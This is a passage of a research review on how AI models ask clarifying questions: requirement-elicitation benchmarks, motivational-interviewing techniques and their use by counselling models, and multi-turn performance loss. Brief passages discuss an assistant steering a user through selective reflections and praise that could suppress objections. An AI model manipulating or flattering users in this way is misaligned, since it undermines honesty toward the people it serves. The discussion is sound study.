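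Suppose a site has four hidden requirements. An interviewer that finds two with its first two questions and then stops has 50% coverage and a perfect TKQR of 1. One that asks eight questions and finds all four, on turns 2, 4, 6 and 8, has 100% coverage but a TKQR of 1.73 ÷ 2.56 = 0.68. TKQR can therefore favour an interviewer that stops early, and makes sense only alongside coverage.

### What the models missed

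Jin and colleagues tested seven models twice, once asking questions directly and once reasoning step by step before each question. In each table cell, the first number is for direct questions and the second is for reasoning.

| Model | Turns | Coverage | TKQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 11.4 / 5.7 | 32% / 19% | 0.35 / 0.41 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 / 5.5 | 19% / 20% | 0.33 / 0.55 |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.9 / 4.5 | 15% / 20% | 0.24 / 0.33 |
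| GPT-5.2 | 20.0 / 8.1 | 13% / 11% | 0.09 / 0.21 |
| Qwen3 235B | 4.2 / 4.5 | 13% / 14% | 0.22 / 0.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.8 / 6.9 | 11% / 10% | 0.11 / 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4 / 5.9 | 8% / 7% | 0.19 / 0.28 |

DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning did best, finding 32% of the hidden requirements. GPT-5.2 nearly always used all 20 turns and still found only 13%, so more questions alone didn't help it. Some other models stopped very early. The evaluator matches each question to at most one hidden requirement, so a four-question interview can find at most four of the roughly six. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

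Reasoning raised TKQR for all seven models but coverage for only three, by at most five points. DeepSeek's coverage fell by 13 points as its interviews halved in length. Shorter interviews probably explain some of the TKQR improvement, but not all of it, since GLM-4.7 and Qwen3 improved while asking slightly more questions.

Nearly every model found 1% or less of the needs about visual style, although any question about colours or layout could have revealed one. The models seem to have treated a website as a set of functions. This may be similar to the problem described in the previous section, where a model doesn't value a question for revealing possibilities it hasn't considered.

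Coverage counts some sensible questions as misses, because the hidden requirements are only the details that annotators happened to remove. A question about password recovery might be worth asking a real customer, but it gets no credit if the original specification never mentioned passwords.

The models mostly asked for new information and seldom clarified what the user had already said. Clarifying questions also appeared to achieve little, as only 4% of GPT-5.2's brought out a requirement, compared with 22% of its other questions. This probably doesn't contradict Ferrari and colleagues, because the evaluator is instructed to look for hidden requirements behind questions that seek new information but has no such instruction for clarifying questions. The percentages also need some caution because the reported numbers of questions are far too small for the reported interview lengths.

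To keep turns comparable, Jin and colleagues required every model to either ask exactly one question per turn or end the interview. Their results therefore can't show whether asking questions one at a time works better or worse than asking several at once. Removing the rule wouldn't be enough to find out, because an evaluator that credits only one requirement per turn would give a message with five good questions the same score as a message with one.

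### Giving the interviewer a plan

Much the same team then tried to improve the scores. In *From Chat to Interview*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue that experienced analysts have a mental map of what to ask about, and that models improvising their questions lack one. Their system, OntoAgent, builds such a map from sample specifications before any interview starts, organized as a three-level tree. For example, "interaction" might have a branch for search, with entries for filters and sorting rules under it.

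When a request arrives, OntoAgent ranks the branches by how relevant they seem. Before each question, it reranks the remaining entries based on the answers so far, picks one, and has a language model phrase the question. If the user says the site needs no login, it drops every entry about logins. After several fruitless questions in one area, it asks whether the user has any other needs there and closes the area if not.

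With GPT-5.1 as its language model, OntoAgent reached 69% coverage on the same 101 websites. The best of five free-form methods, which warned the model about common interviewer mistakes, reached 52%. OntoAgent's advantage came almost entirely from style requirements, of which it found 55% and the other method found 17%. OntoAgent found 74% of interaction requirements and 64% of content requirements, compared with 70% and 65% for the other method.

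Jin and colleagues also added the parts of OntoAgent one at a time. A bare model covered 13%. Adding the tree raised this to 41%, and ranking the branches once at the start raised it to 58%. Re-ranking after each answer brought it to 64%, and dropping rejected branches brought it to 69%. About four fifths of the improvement therefore came from preparation, before the system reacted to any answers. In Gui and colleagues' psychiatric interviews, a sensible fixed form similarly accounted for most of the gain over random questions. The last two parts of OntoAgent, which react to answers, mattered more for timing, raising TKQR from 0.37 to 0.59.

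The tree suits this test unusually well. Its top-level categories, interaction, content and style, are the same three that the environment scores. Jin and colleagues built the lower levels from the training half of the collection that supplied the test websites. They didn't use any test sites, but the sites they used were so similar that the tree is close to an ideal checklist. Someone asking for a sprint plan, a divorce letter or a training schedule would need a different tree, and nobody has tested one for such requests. Building a tree doesn't take much material, though. Five sample specifications per type of site were enough for the 69%, and fifteen raised it only to 73%.

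The choice of language model also mattered less with OntoAgent. Six other models reached between 55% and 68%, and Claude Opus 4.5, which had found 8% on its own, found 63%. This suggests that the models could already phrase good questions and mainly needed something to prompt them to ask. Even Korn and colleagues' short prompt, which tells the model to "bombard the stakeholder with questions", covered 39% of the requirements on the same websites, compared with 13% for a bare model. The 13% is therefore partly a result of how the researchers instructed the model. It is also a little uncertain, because the scores listed for GPT-5.1 are identical to those that *ReqElicitGym* reports for GPT-5.2.

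### When people answer the questions

People tend to say more than a question asks for, whereas simulated users reveal only what is asked. Korn and colleagues had students play the owner of a hair salon or the manager of a group of ski resorts while GPT-4o interviewed them by chat. When asked about staff roles, one student described who should have access to what and then counted the ski teachers, front desk staff, inventory managers and kitchen workers. In the 16 interviews that used the short prompt, the chatbot fully elicited 61% of the requirements and partly elicited another 13%.

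These results aren't directly comparable with the 39% that the same prompt achieved on the simulated websites. The salon brief contained only eight requirements and the ski brief twelve, the students had just read them, and two reviewers judged success from a summary of each interview. But people who volunteer information may make an interviewer's job much easier than the simulation suggests.

Korn and colleagues found no significant difference in how many requirements were elicited by a short interview prompt and a longer one with detailed guidelines. The long prompt made the interviews more orderly, with more reliable summaries at the end, while the short prompt produced more questions that built on earlier answers. About 60% of the short prompt's questions depended closely on the conversation or added a new idea to it, against 43% for the long one. Adapting more to each answer therefore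 didn't clearly bring out more requirements here.

Both prompts told the model to ask one question at a time, or two if they concerned the same topic. Korn and colleagues added this rule because early versions overwhelmed people by asking many questions at once. The rule is a reasonable design choice based on trial runs, in some of which the researchers played the customer. They didn't compare asking one question at a time with asking many at once, so the trial runs are weak evidence that the first approach draws out more.

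To study single questions, Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o write the next question at 20 points in their recorded interviews. Online raters saw either these questions or the ones the interviewers had asked, and scored the two sets almost equally for relevance, clarity and likely informativeness. In a second experiment, GPT-4o and a human analyst each tried to write a question that avoided a particular mistake, and raters preferred GPT-4o's version in 87 of 128 pairs. When GPT-4o had to avoid all 14 mistakes at once, only one question in 30 did so. Nobody answered these questions, so the ratings measure how good the questions looked, not what they would have brought out.

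A more recent study, *AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Singhal, Carvalho and Breaux, 2026), tested a model's help in live interviews between people. It compared 21 untrained interviewers, who had a generated script and a live display of the topics covered, with 22 trained interviewers who wrote their own scripts. The assisted interviewers covered fewer topics (9.6 against 14.5) but asked roughly three times as many follow-up questions on each. Their interviews also produced a larger share of specific, low-level requirements (65% against 60%).

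This looks like a trade of breadth for depth, though the scripts explain some of it. Both groups prepared about 19 questions, but the generated scripts grouped them into half as many topics. Singhal and colleagues also recruited the two groups separately, so they can't distinguish the effect of the tool from that of the training or the people. The assisted interviewers valued the topic display most, and 86% called it useful. Only 48% found the suggested follow-up questions useful, and they used one in five suggestions word for word. People seem to want help remembering what they haven't covered more than help wording the next question, which fits what the tree did for OntoAgent.

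### Users who never agreed to an interview

The people in these studies knew they were there to answer questions. Singhal and colleagues asked for sessions of 20 to 30 minutes, and their assisted interviewers took an average of 54 turns. By contrast, the manager asked for a sprint plan and probably expects to read one within a minute. When interviewees in Korn and colleagues' study said they were short of time or interest, the chatbot wrapped up quickly and skipped the steps most likely to reveal an omission, which were its closing summary and its question about whom else to consult.

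High coverage after 20 turns is therefore of limited use to an assistant with a casual user. The first few turns matter more, but there is little evidence about them. On six websites that Jin and colleagues examined closely, OntoAgent often found important requirements within three to five turns, while the free-form methods tended to stall at the start. Six students with software backgrounds also tried OntoAgent on the salon and ski briefs. They rated its efficiency at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 5.3 for the best alternative, but they too had set aside about 20 minutes for each interview.

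A plan can still help when there is time for only one question, because the assistant can go through it without involving the user. A plan for improving a work process might cover what happens before the work starts, while people do it, and after they finish. The manager's request concerns only the middle part. The assistant would find the question about finished work by checking the request against the plan, and the manager would see one short question instead of an interview.

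Some needs may not require a question. A quick draft could bring out style preferences at least as well as asking, because a customer who dislikes green will notice a green website immediately. But a draft of the sprint plan wouldn't bring out the approvals.

Casual users are also more likely to be unsure what they want, and an assistant's help can then replace their answer. When Korn and colleagues' chatbot asked one student how a customer would make a booking, the student replied, "I'm not really sure, could you help me with that?" The chatbot wrote a complete scenario. If the student accepts it, the scenario becomes a requirement that the chatbot wrote rather than elicited, and a coverage score counts it the same as a need the student already had.

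## What motivational interviewing shows about questions, reflections and confrontation

Counsellors also have to be careful not to answer for their clients. If a counsellor lists the reasons to stop drinking, the client can agree with every one and carry on drinking. Motivational interviewing is a counselling method that helps people who are ambivalent about a change voice their own reasons for it. William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed it for problem drinking, and counsellors now also use it for smoking, diet, gambling and missed medication.

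Motivational interviewing grew out of an unexpected finding, described in *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* (Miller and Rose, 2009). Miller trained nine counsellors to deliver a behavioural treatment for drinking and to listen with empathy. The counsellors' empathy accounted for about two thirds of the variation in their clients' drinking six months later. Nine counsellors is a tiny sample, but the result drew attention to how counsellors talk as well as what treatment they deliver.

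### Questions and reflections

Suppose a client says, "A drink helps me relax, but I feel terrible every morning." The first half is sustain talk, an argument for carrying on as before, and the second half is change talk, anything the client says in favour of changing.

The counsellor could ask an open question, such as "What are those mornings like?", which allows a wide range of answers. A closed question, such as "How many drinks did you have last night?", calls for a short answer. The counsellor could also make a reflection, a statement of what the client said or implied. A simple reflection repeats or rephrases what the client said ("You wake up feeling awful"). A complex reflection adds meaning or emphasis ("You drink to feel better, and by morning you feel worse").

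That complex reflection also develops discrepancy, which means helping a client notice the gap between what they are doing and what they want. The client hears two of their own statements side by side and can conclude that the drinking is a mistake without the counsellor saying so.

The same technique could help with the sprint plan. Suppose the manager says the team finishes nearly everything on time but customers still complain about slow releases, and proposes weekly sprints as the solution. If the assistant asks how many items the team finishes per sprint, the manager might say eight, and the conversation would move on to planning. If the assistant instead says, "So you expect customers to get features sooner once the team works in shorter cycles," the manager might agree, but then add that the features would still have to get through legal.

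The reflection states the manager's theory, so the manager can disagree with it, while the question about items per sprint only asks for a detail within that theory. The assistant can offer the reflection without suspecting that approvals exist, as long as it notices that the request depends on a link between sprint length and release dates. An open question about what happens to finished work would probably work just as well, but the assistant would have to think to ask about that stage.

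The manager might just say "exactly", in which case the reflection brings out nothing new. The reflection resembles the assumptions that some assistants attach to a finished plan, but it comes before the plan and on its own, so the manager is more likely to respond to it.

### Why counsellors avoid a run of questions

Miller and Rollnick warn counsellors about the "question-answer trap", in which the client answers each question briefly and waits for the next, so the counsellor soon ends up choosing every topic. The client may also come to see the counsellor as an expert who will provide the solution after collecting enough answers. A reflection instead lets the client decide what to add.

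The *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual*, or MITI (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2014), is the standard way to check whether counsellors follow the method. Trained raters listen to a session, count the counsellor's questions and reflections, and score broader qualities such as empathy. A reflection-to-question ratio of 1 counts as fair and 2 as good. At least 40% of the reflections should be complex for a fair rating, and at least 50% for a good one.

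A counsellor who asks 20 questions and makes 30 reflections has a reflection-to-question ratio of 1.5. An assistant that asks five clarifying questions and makes no reflections has a ratio of zero, however good its questions are. These benchmarks measure whether a counsellor is practising motivational interviewing, and they may or may not predict better conversations.

### What clients say next

Apodaca, Jackson and colleagues (2016), in *Which Individual Therapist Behaviors Elicit Client Change Talk and Sustain Talk*, looked at what clients said immediately after each kind of therapist remark. They coded 29,673 utterances from 92 sessions in which eight therapists talked about harmful drinking with college students whose university had required them to attend.

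| Therapist's remark | Followed by change talk | Followed by sustain talk | Followed by neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | 41% | 20% | 39% |
| Affirmation (praise or encouragement) | 40% | 5% | 55% |
| Simple reflection | 37% | 16% | 47% |
| Complex reflection | 37% | 16% | 47% |
| Closed question | 23% | 7% | 70% |
| Giving information | 15% | 6% | 79% |

Open questions did at least as well as reflections at getting students to talk about changing, but they also brought out the most sustain talk. The main contrast was between closed questions and everything that gave students room to explore, which fits poorly with a rule that treats all questions alike. The therapists' ratio of reflections to questions was about 1.04 based on the total counts, just enough to meet the fair benchmark.

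Simple reflections also did as well as complex ones, which are harder to learn. However, the coders agreed only moderately on which reflections were simple and which were complex, and that could have hidden a difference.

The coding ignored whether a remark was about changing or not changing, which seems to matter more than the remark's form. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Smoking Cessation* analysed 109 sessions with heart patients who smoked. Change talk followed 76% of reflections and 66% of questions about quitting. Sustain talk followed 58% of both reflections and questions about continuing to smoke. A similar analysis of 66 sessions with schizophrenia patients, *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence*, also found that sustain talk followed 58% of questions about not taking medication.

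Some of this is nearly inevitable, because someone who is asked "Why might you want to quit?" can hardly answer without giving a reason to quit. The pattern is still a problem for an assistant that doesn't yet know what the user should do. If it asks the manager what weekly sprints would improve, it will hear arguments for weekly sprints, and making those arguments may leave the manager more convinced.

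These sequences can't prove that the remarks caused the replies, since therapists choose what to say partly from how the client is doing. Glynn and Moyers (2010), in *Chasing change talk*, therefore controlled the counsellor's style. Nine clinical psychology students talked to 47 undergraduates who had concerns about their drinking. Each counsellor alternated between trying to evoke change talk and doing a functional analysis, which examines what leads to a person's drinking and what follows from it. The share of change talk was much higher when counsellors tried to evoke it, with an effect size of 1.19 standard deviations.

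Each student took part in both conditions, so differences between students can't explain the result. The result is good evidence that an interviewer can quickly change what someone says. But the clinicians changed their topics and goals along with their style, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reflections from the effect of questions.

*A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) provides the broadest evidence, combining 36 studies of 3,025 people. Counsellors who used more of the method's recommended skills, such as open questions, reflections and affirmations, heard more change talk (a correlation of 0.55) but also more sustain talk (0.40). In theory, these skills should reduce sustain talk. Sessions ranged from 15 minutes to two hours, which probably inflates both correlations because longer sessions contain more of every kind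 of talk.

Magill and colleagues also used proportions, which reduce that problem. The share of change talk had a correlation of only 0.11 with the share of a counsellor's remarks that followed the method, 0.05 with the share of reflections that were complex, and 0.03 with the reflection-to-question ratio. The last of these wasn't distinguishable from zero. Counsellors in these studies were mostly competent, so the results don't rule out harm from questioning without any reflections. But they give little reason to expect that moving from one reflection per question to two would bring out more of what a client has left unsaid.

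The link with sustain talk is partly useful for an assistant. A counsellor hopes to hear less sustain talk, the client's case against changing, but an assistant helping with a plan usually needs to hear both sides. The manager's "they'd still have to get through legal" is an argument against the plan the manager came in with, and an assistant that drew out only enthusiasm would miss it.

### What clients later do

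In the best-known experiment on confrontation, Miller, Benefield and Tonigan (*Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking*, 1993) randomly assigned 42 problem drinkers to a two-session check-up with a confrontational counsellor, the same check-up with a client-centred counsellor, or a waiting list. The confrontational style produced significantly more resistance, and clients who resisted more had worse outcomes a year later.

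The two styles in this study didn't differ in their overall effect on drinking, so the experiment doesn't show that confrontation makes people drink more, although counsellors often cite it as evidence of that. Across the whole intervention, drinking fell by 57% within six weeks, and the reduction lasted for a year. The stronger evidence against confrontation is that the more a therapist confronted a client, the more that client tended to drink a year later (r = 0.65). Random assignment doesn't show what caused this correlation, because therapists may have confronted the clients who were already drinking most or showing least interest in stopping.

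The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the counselling style affected what people said during the session than that it affected what they did afterwards. It included so few people that it could also have missed a moderate difference in drinking between the styles.

In Magill and colleagues' meta-analysis, the amount of change talk had no detectable relationship with later behaviour. More sustain talk predicted a worse outcome (0.19), and a higher proportion of change talk predicted less of the risky behaviour (−0.16). Both relationships are weak, each accounting for less than 4% of the variation in outcomes. They may also reflect motivation the client already had, since a person determined to keep drinking will presumably argue for it.

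The results for change talk may be weak because some of it is only a polite answer to a leading question. The type of change talk may also matter. *Do what you say and say what you are going to do* (Magill, Bernstein and Hoadley, 2019) found that some subtypes of change talk and sustain talk predict outcomes better than others. "I know I should cut down" and "I'm not buying any this weekend" both count as change talk, but they probably don't predict the same thing.

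Empathy's correlation with outcomes was close to zero and not significant, which is weaker than the method's origins would suggest. But most counsellors in the meta-analysis already scored well on empathy, so the small differences between them couldn't explain much of the variation in outcomes. Magill and colleagues recommend studying empathy in ordinary clinics instead of trials.

There is less evidence about pacing. Magill and colleagues cite a 2003 finding by Amrhein and colleagues that statements of commitment late in a session predicted which clients had responded to treatment a year later. Apodaca and colleagues suggest that exploring both sides may be useful early on, with sustain talk ideally declining as the session proceeds, but they measured only the reply immediately after each remark. The suggestion is plausible for assistants too, since an objection can still change the plan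 in the second turn but may mean rewriting it by the tenth.

### Language models as counsellors

Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2025), in *CAMI*, had language models counsel simulated clients whose profiles came from 38 recorded sessions. They tried five designs on both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and nine of the ten agents asked more questions than they made reflections. GPT-4o with a basic prompt made 0.18 reflections per question. Only the researchers' own system, CAMI, running on Llama, made more reflections than questions, with a ratio of 1.11. Human counsellors made 1.28 reflections per question in high-quality sessions and 0.34 in poor ones.

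Yang and colleagues found that almost every reply from the agents asked a question to keep the session going. Assessors with counselling experience objected to the number of questions and also complained that CAMI kept reflecting the positive side of the client's problem behaviour. A correctly formed reflection can therefore still reinforce the problem behaviour.

CAMI's clearest advantage came from exploring topics. The system has a tree of possible motives, such as health, money and family, and uses the client's reactions to move between them. Adding the tree increased the share of simulated clients who ended up motivated to change, from 38% to 53% with GPT-4o and from 43% to 51% with Llama. A similar tree helped models find unstated website requirements, and in both cases the models seem to have needed help deciding what to ask about.

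The same group later tried to make counselling models think more like counsellors (Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026, *MIThinker*). A small trained model writes an assessment of the client and a strategy, and a larger model uses both to reply. This raised GPT-4o's ratio from 0.28 to 1.17. CAMI on a Llama model scored 0.83 in this paper but 1.11 in the earlier one, so small differences between systems shouldn't carry much weight.

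*Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2026) appears to show that models no longer prefer questions to reflections. The researchers gave ten models a detailed prompt and had them write the counsellor's side of existing conversations. On 96 conversations written for training purposes, only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 had a median of more than two reflections per question. The researchers then tested those two models and Grok 3 on 34 real sessions. All three had ratios above 2.8, compared with 1.2 for the psychiatrist who had conducted the sessions. About 96% of the models' reflections were complex, compared with 39% of the psychiatrist's.

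The models' replies were much longer, though, with a median of 27 to 46 words depending on the model, compared with 7 for the psychiatrist. A long reply can contain several reflections and end with a question, which gives a good ratio of reflections to questions even if every turn includes one. Jha and colleagues penalised length in their overall ranking, and Gemini still came first in 26 of the 34 sessions.

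The clients' lines were also fixed. Each model replied to what the client had said to a human, and the next client line came from the original transcript regardless of the model's reply. This makes the comparison consistent, but the benchmark can only measure how closely replies follow the method, not what they would elicit. For example, a 45-word reflection might leave a real client with nothing to add, and the benchmark wouldn't detect this.

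Newer models can have this habit too. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 for all its counsellors, and none reached a ratio of 1. *Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems* (Zeng and Nakano, 2025) tested a GPT-4o system with 192 people and reported its frequent questions as a strength, because they were aimed at change talk. The study had to leave CAMI out of the live test, partly because it took more than 28 seconds per reply. The preference for questions therefore seems to depend heavily on the prompt and design, and it isn't obviously a fault.

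### What the simulated clients assume

Zhu and colleagues also show how much these results depend on the client. They built simulated smokers from 83 profiles of real smokers. A generic version had the whole profile from the start. A stricter version had three stages, in which the counsellor had to bring out both sides of the client's ambivalence, then strengthen the case for change, and only then discuss next steps. This version revealed at most one new fact per turn, only when the counsellor asked for it, and revealed nothing new if the counsellor asked for three or more kinds of information at once. Success meant the client committed to a next step.

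| Counsellor | Reflections per question, stricter client | Success, generic client | Success, stricter client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately confrontational | 0.17 | 89% | 0% |
| Prompted to follow the method | 0.90 | 94% | 23% |
| Same prompt, plus signals about the client's state | 0.63 | 100% | 99% |

Of the two counsellors that followed the method, the one with the lower ratio succeeded far more often. It had a large advantage because it saw the signals that the simulator used to decide when to move on, so the comparison can't show that fewer reflections are better. It still shows that a counsellor can score higher on the ratio while doing much worse at the task.

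The confrontational counsellor's dramatic results provide very little evidence about confrontation, because Zhu and colleagues built in the failure by programming the stricter client to refuse or to argue for smoking whenever the counsellor departed from the method. The generic client, by contrast, gave in too easily, yielding to nearly nine out of ten confrontational counsellors. The penalty for requesting several things at once is also a design decision, so it isn't evidence that people respond badly to batched questions.

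Both simulations also often added facts that weren't in the information they had. When the counsellor followed the method, this happened in 55% of replies from the generic version and 47% from the stricter one, compared with 7% for real smokers talking to the same chatbot. If a counsellor seems to elicit a great deal from such a simulated client, some of it may be made up.

### The case for borrowing the method

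The manager's situation differs from problem drinking, but there are reasons to think the method would transfer. An assistant can use it to bring out an assumption without first guessing what is wrong with it. It also works in a single short message, which suits a user who hasn't agreed to an interview. And a manager who mentions the approvals unprompted has less reason to feel corrected than one who hears about them from the assistant.

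Developing discrepancy could help with the next step. Once the approvals have come up, the assistant might say, "The team finishes on time, releases then wait three weeks for approval, and you're hoping shorter sprints will get them out sooner." Without calling the premise false, the assistant has put the manager's own facts next to the manager's own goal, much as the analyst did with the physician whose diagnosis software had the wrong objective. A manager who sees the problem can revise the plan without conceding an argument.

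Motivational interviewing also includes giving information. *From Persuasion to Partnership* (2026), a review of the method for veterinary practice, describes a sequence called ask-provide-ask. The practitioner asks what the client already knows, asks permission to add to it, gives the information, and then asks what the client makes of it. That final question may be important, since in Apodaca and colleagues' sessions 79% of replies to information had nothing to do with changing. In *Implementation of male-specific motivational interviewing in Malawi* (2026), counsellors working with men on long-term treatment relied most on giving information and asking questions. They used the questions to find gaps in what the men knew, and filled those gaps with information.

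### The case against

The method assumes that the client already has most of the knowledge and doubt it draws on. A drinker usually knows that drinking causes trouble and has mixed feelings about stopping. The manager only partly fits this assumption, because they know about the approvals but have no doubts about weekly sprints. Someone who has the wrong filing deadline or the wrong dose of a medicine may have neither the relevant fact nor any doubt. Reflections can't draw out knowledge the user doesn't have, so in those cases the user needs a plain correction.

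Counsellors using the method also know which way to steer, because drinking less is very likely better for the client. An assistant that hasn't yet worked out whether the sprints are the problem doesn't know which way to steer, and selective reflections could push the manager further into a mistake. If it has worked out the answer, reflecting selectively until the manager agrees is arguably less honest than stating it.

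A reflection can also sound like agreement. "You feel that long sprints are holding releases back" accurately describes the manager's belief, but the manager may hear it as support. If the assistant then writes the plan, the false premise becomes common ground, apparently with the assistant's approval. Affirmation carries a similar risk. In Apodaca and colleagues' study, it was the only therapist behaviour associated with both more change talk and less sustain talk, and an assistant that praises the manager's idea could well suppress the one objection it needed to hear.

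*Realist-informed review of motivational interviewing for adolescent health behaviors* says that therapists using the method do not confront mistaken or unhelpful beliefs. The confrontation code that Apodaca and colleagues used applies when a therapist "corrects", shames, ridicules or argues with a client. Rewarding an AI assistant for avoiding everything under that code would train it not to correct people. Practice can be less strict than the code, since Yang and colleagues designed CAMI to address incorrect beliefs as part of its counselling.

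The research is also limited as evidence about challenging because it puts correction and ridicule under one label. No therapist confronted anyone in the 92 sessions that Apodaca and colleagues coded, so their data can't show how people respond to confrontation. Miller, Benefield and Tonigan compared whole styles of counselling. Their finding about resistance is a good reason not to argue with people about their drinking, but it doesn't show that the manager would react the same way to a polite sentence about release dates, which would concern a queue rather than judge how the manager lives.

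### Whether to ask permission first

A correction still achieves nothing if the manager rejects it. Asking "Can I raise a possible problem with this plan?" may make the correction more welcome, but it takes a turn and gives the assistant no new information about the releases, so it only helps if it changes how the manager responds.

The earlier sprint example gives a rough idea of how large that change would have to be. With 95% certainty about the approvals and a difference of 8 points between the right plan and the wrong one, each extra percentage point of acceptance is worth 0.95 × 0.01 × 8 = 0.076 points. If the permission question and the extra turn together take 0.4 points' worth of the manager's time, asking must raise acceptance by more than about five percentage points to be worthwhile.

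That seems possible for a manager who has already announced the new sprints to the company, but unlikely for one who is just trying out an idea. The assistant can avoid most of the downside by putting the correction and the final question in one message. It could say that shorter sprints won't shorten the approval wait, and ask whether legal and security could start their checks earlier. The manager can still object if they know something the assistant doesn't.

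## Simulated conversations: full prompts, staged disclosure and clarifying questions

The manager might mention the approvals only after the assistant has drafted a sprint plan. Language models often do much worse when facts arrive in stages like this than when they all come in the first message, even though the assistant ends up with the same facts and ought to give the same advice.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, compared full prompts with staged disclosure by splitting 600 instructions into pieces. One is an arithmetic problem about Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes, and needs 60. In the staged version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals the other facts at most one per turn. GPT-4o-mini played the user and chose whichever fact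 best fitted the conversation. It supplied facts whether or not the model asked for them, so the model did not have to elicit them.

The experiment had five conditions. The scores below are percentages, averaged over four kinds of task: writing code, querying databases, calling software tools and solving maths problems.

| Condition | What the model receives | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
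| Full | The original instruction in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| Concatenated | All the pieces as a list in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| Staged | At most one new piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| Repeated information | Each turn restates the earlier pieces and adds one | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| Recap | A staged conversation, then a message restating everything | 76.6 | 66.5 |

The full and concatenated conditions differed only in wording, which had little effect. The concatenated and staged conditions contained the same pieces, so the drop of more than 30 points between them came from spreading the pieces over turns. Scores dropped even though the staged format had an advantage, since a model could attempt an answer at every turn and the simulation stopped as soon as one was correct.

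Repeating the information tests whether models score lower because they lose track of what the user said earlier. It recovered only 18% of GPT-4o's loss and 31% of GPT-4o-mini's, so forgetting is at most part of the problem. In the recap condition, the last message contains the same facts as the concatenated prompt, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower. Something in the earlier conversation therefore still lowered its score after it had been given all the facts together.

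The main experiment covered 15 models and added two tasks, captioning tables and summarising documents. Scores in the concatenated condition averaged 95% of those for the full prompt, but staged scores were 39% lower than full-prompt scores in relative terms, averaged across tasks. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 93% to 46% on database queries and from 92% to 71% on maths.

Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues ran every instruction ten times. In staged conversations, each model's good runs (90th percentile) were only 16% worse, but the gap between its good and bad runs (10th percentile) more than doubled, to about 50 points. The same model with the same facts might therefore succeed in one conversation and fail in the next.

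Splitting an instruction into stages seems to matter more than the number of stages. In a smaller test, Laban and colleagues split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces, and both GPT-4o models became much less reliable with just two. A manager who adds one forgotten fact in a second message may therefore reduce the assistant's reliability about as much as one who takes eight messages.

### Newer models

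All 15 of those models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 39% figure shouldn't be applied to current ones, but the effect has persisted. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on the same four tasks, with the pieces in a natural order so that jumbled facts couldn't explain the result. GPT-5.2's average score fell from 92.7% with the full prompt to 48.5% with the pieces. (Its four full-prompt scores actually average 91.1%, but the drop is still large.) DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning before each reply, fell from 94.7% to 60.8%.

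Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. In about a third of their comparisons (977 of 2,989), models did clearly worse in the staged conversation than with the full prompt. The size of the loss depended on the model and the task, and the best models on full prompts weren't necessarily the most robust. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports losses of at least 31% on staged maths problems before any special training. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that letting models look things up doesn't remove the gap, which appeared on average with every retrieval method it tested.

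### Early guesses or misread intentions

Laban and colleagues think models answer too early and then rely too heavily on that answer. A model told only that Jay is getting ready for a snowball fight makes up the missing numbers and writes a complete solution. When the user provides the real numbers, the model patches that solution instead of starting again. Long replies make this worse because they contain more assumptions, which the model can later treat as things the user said. This may be why the two reasoning models in the test, whose replies were about a third longer, did no better than the others.

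Liu and colleagues agree that models guess early, but consider this a sensible result of training them to be helpful. They blame a mismatch between what users mean and what models take them to mean. If a user ignores a draft and adds another fact, the model may treat the silence as approval even if the user is unhappy with the draft. Silence also counts as acceptance in the philosophers' account of accommodation, but here it is the model's own assumption that goes unchallenged.

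Liu and colleagues add a second model, the mediator, which rewrites the conversation as one complete request for the assistant. It follows guidelines that another model drew from a few failed conversations paired with full prompts that worked. The mediator raised GPT-5.2's score from 48.5% to 72.6% and GPT-4o-mini's from 53.6% to 73.9%. With GPT-4o-mini, a summary of the conversation reached only 54.7%, and a tool that stores facts about the user reached 56.5%. Liu and colleagues conclude that models need help understanding the user rather than help remembering.

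This doesn't really separate the two explanations. Under the example guidelines that Liu and colleagues print, the mediator must use only details from the user and ignore the assistant's replies. It therefore also discards the assistant's early guesses, as Laban and colleagues would recommend.

The theoretical half of the argument is weaker. Liu and colleagues argue that larger models can't solve the problem because the conversation doesn't contain the missing information. That is true in the first turn, but by the last turn the user has revealed everything, and the concatenated condition shows that models can use exactly those pieces. They also describe a constant loss of about 60% across models, but that is roughly the share of the score that models kept.

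Li, Li and colleagues tested the early-guess explanation more directly. They took finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last reply again. If the model's own guesses were the main problem, its last replies should have improved a lot, but the average gain across 2,973 conversations was only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

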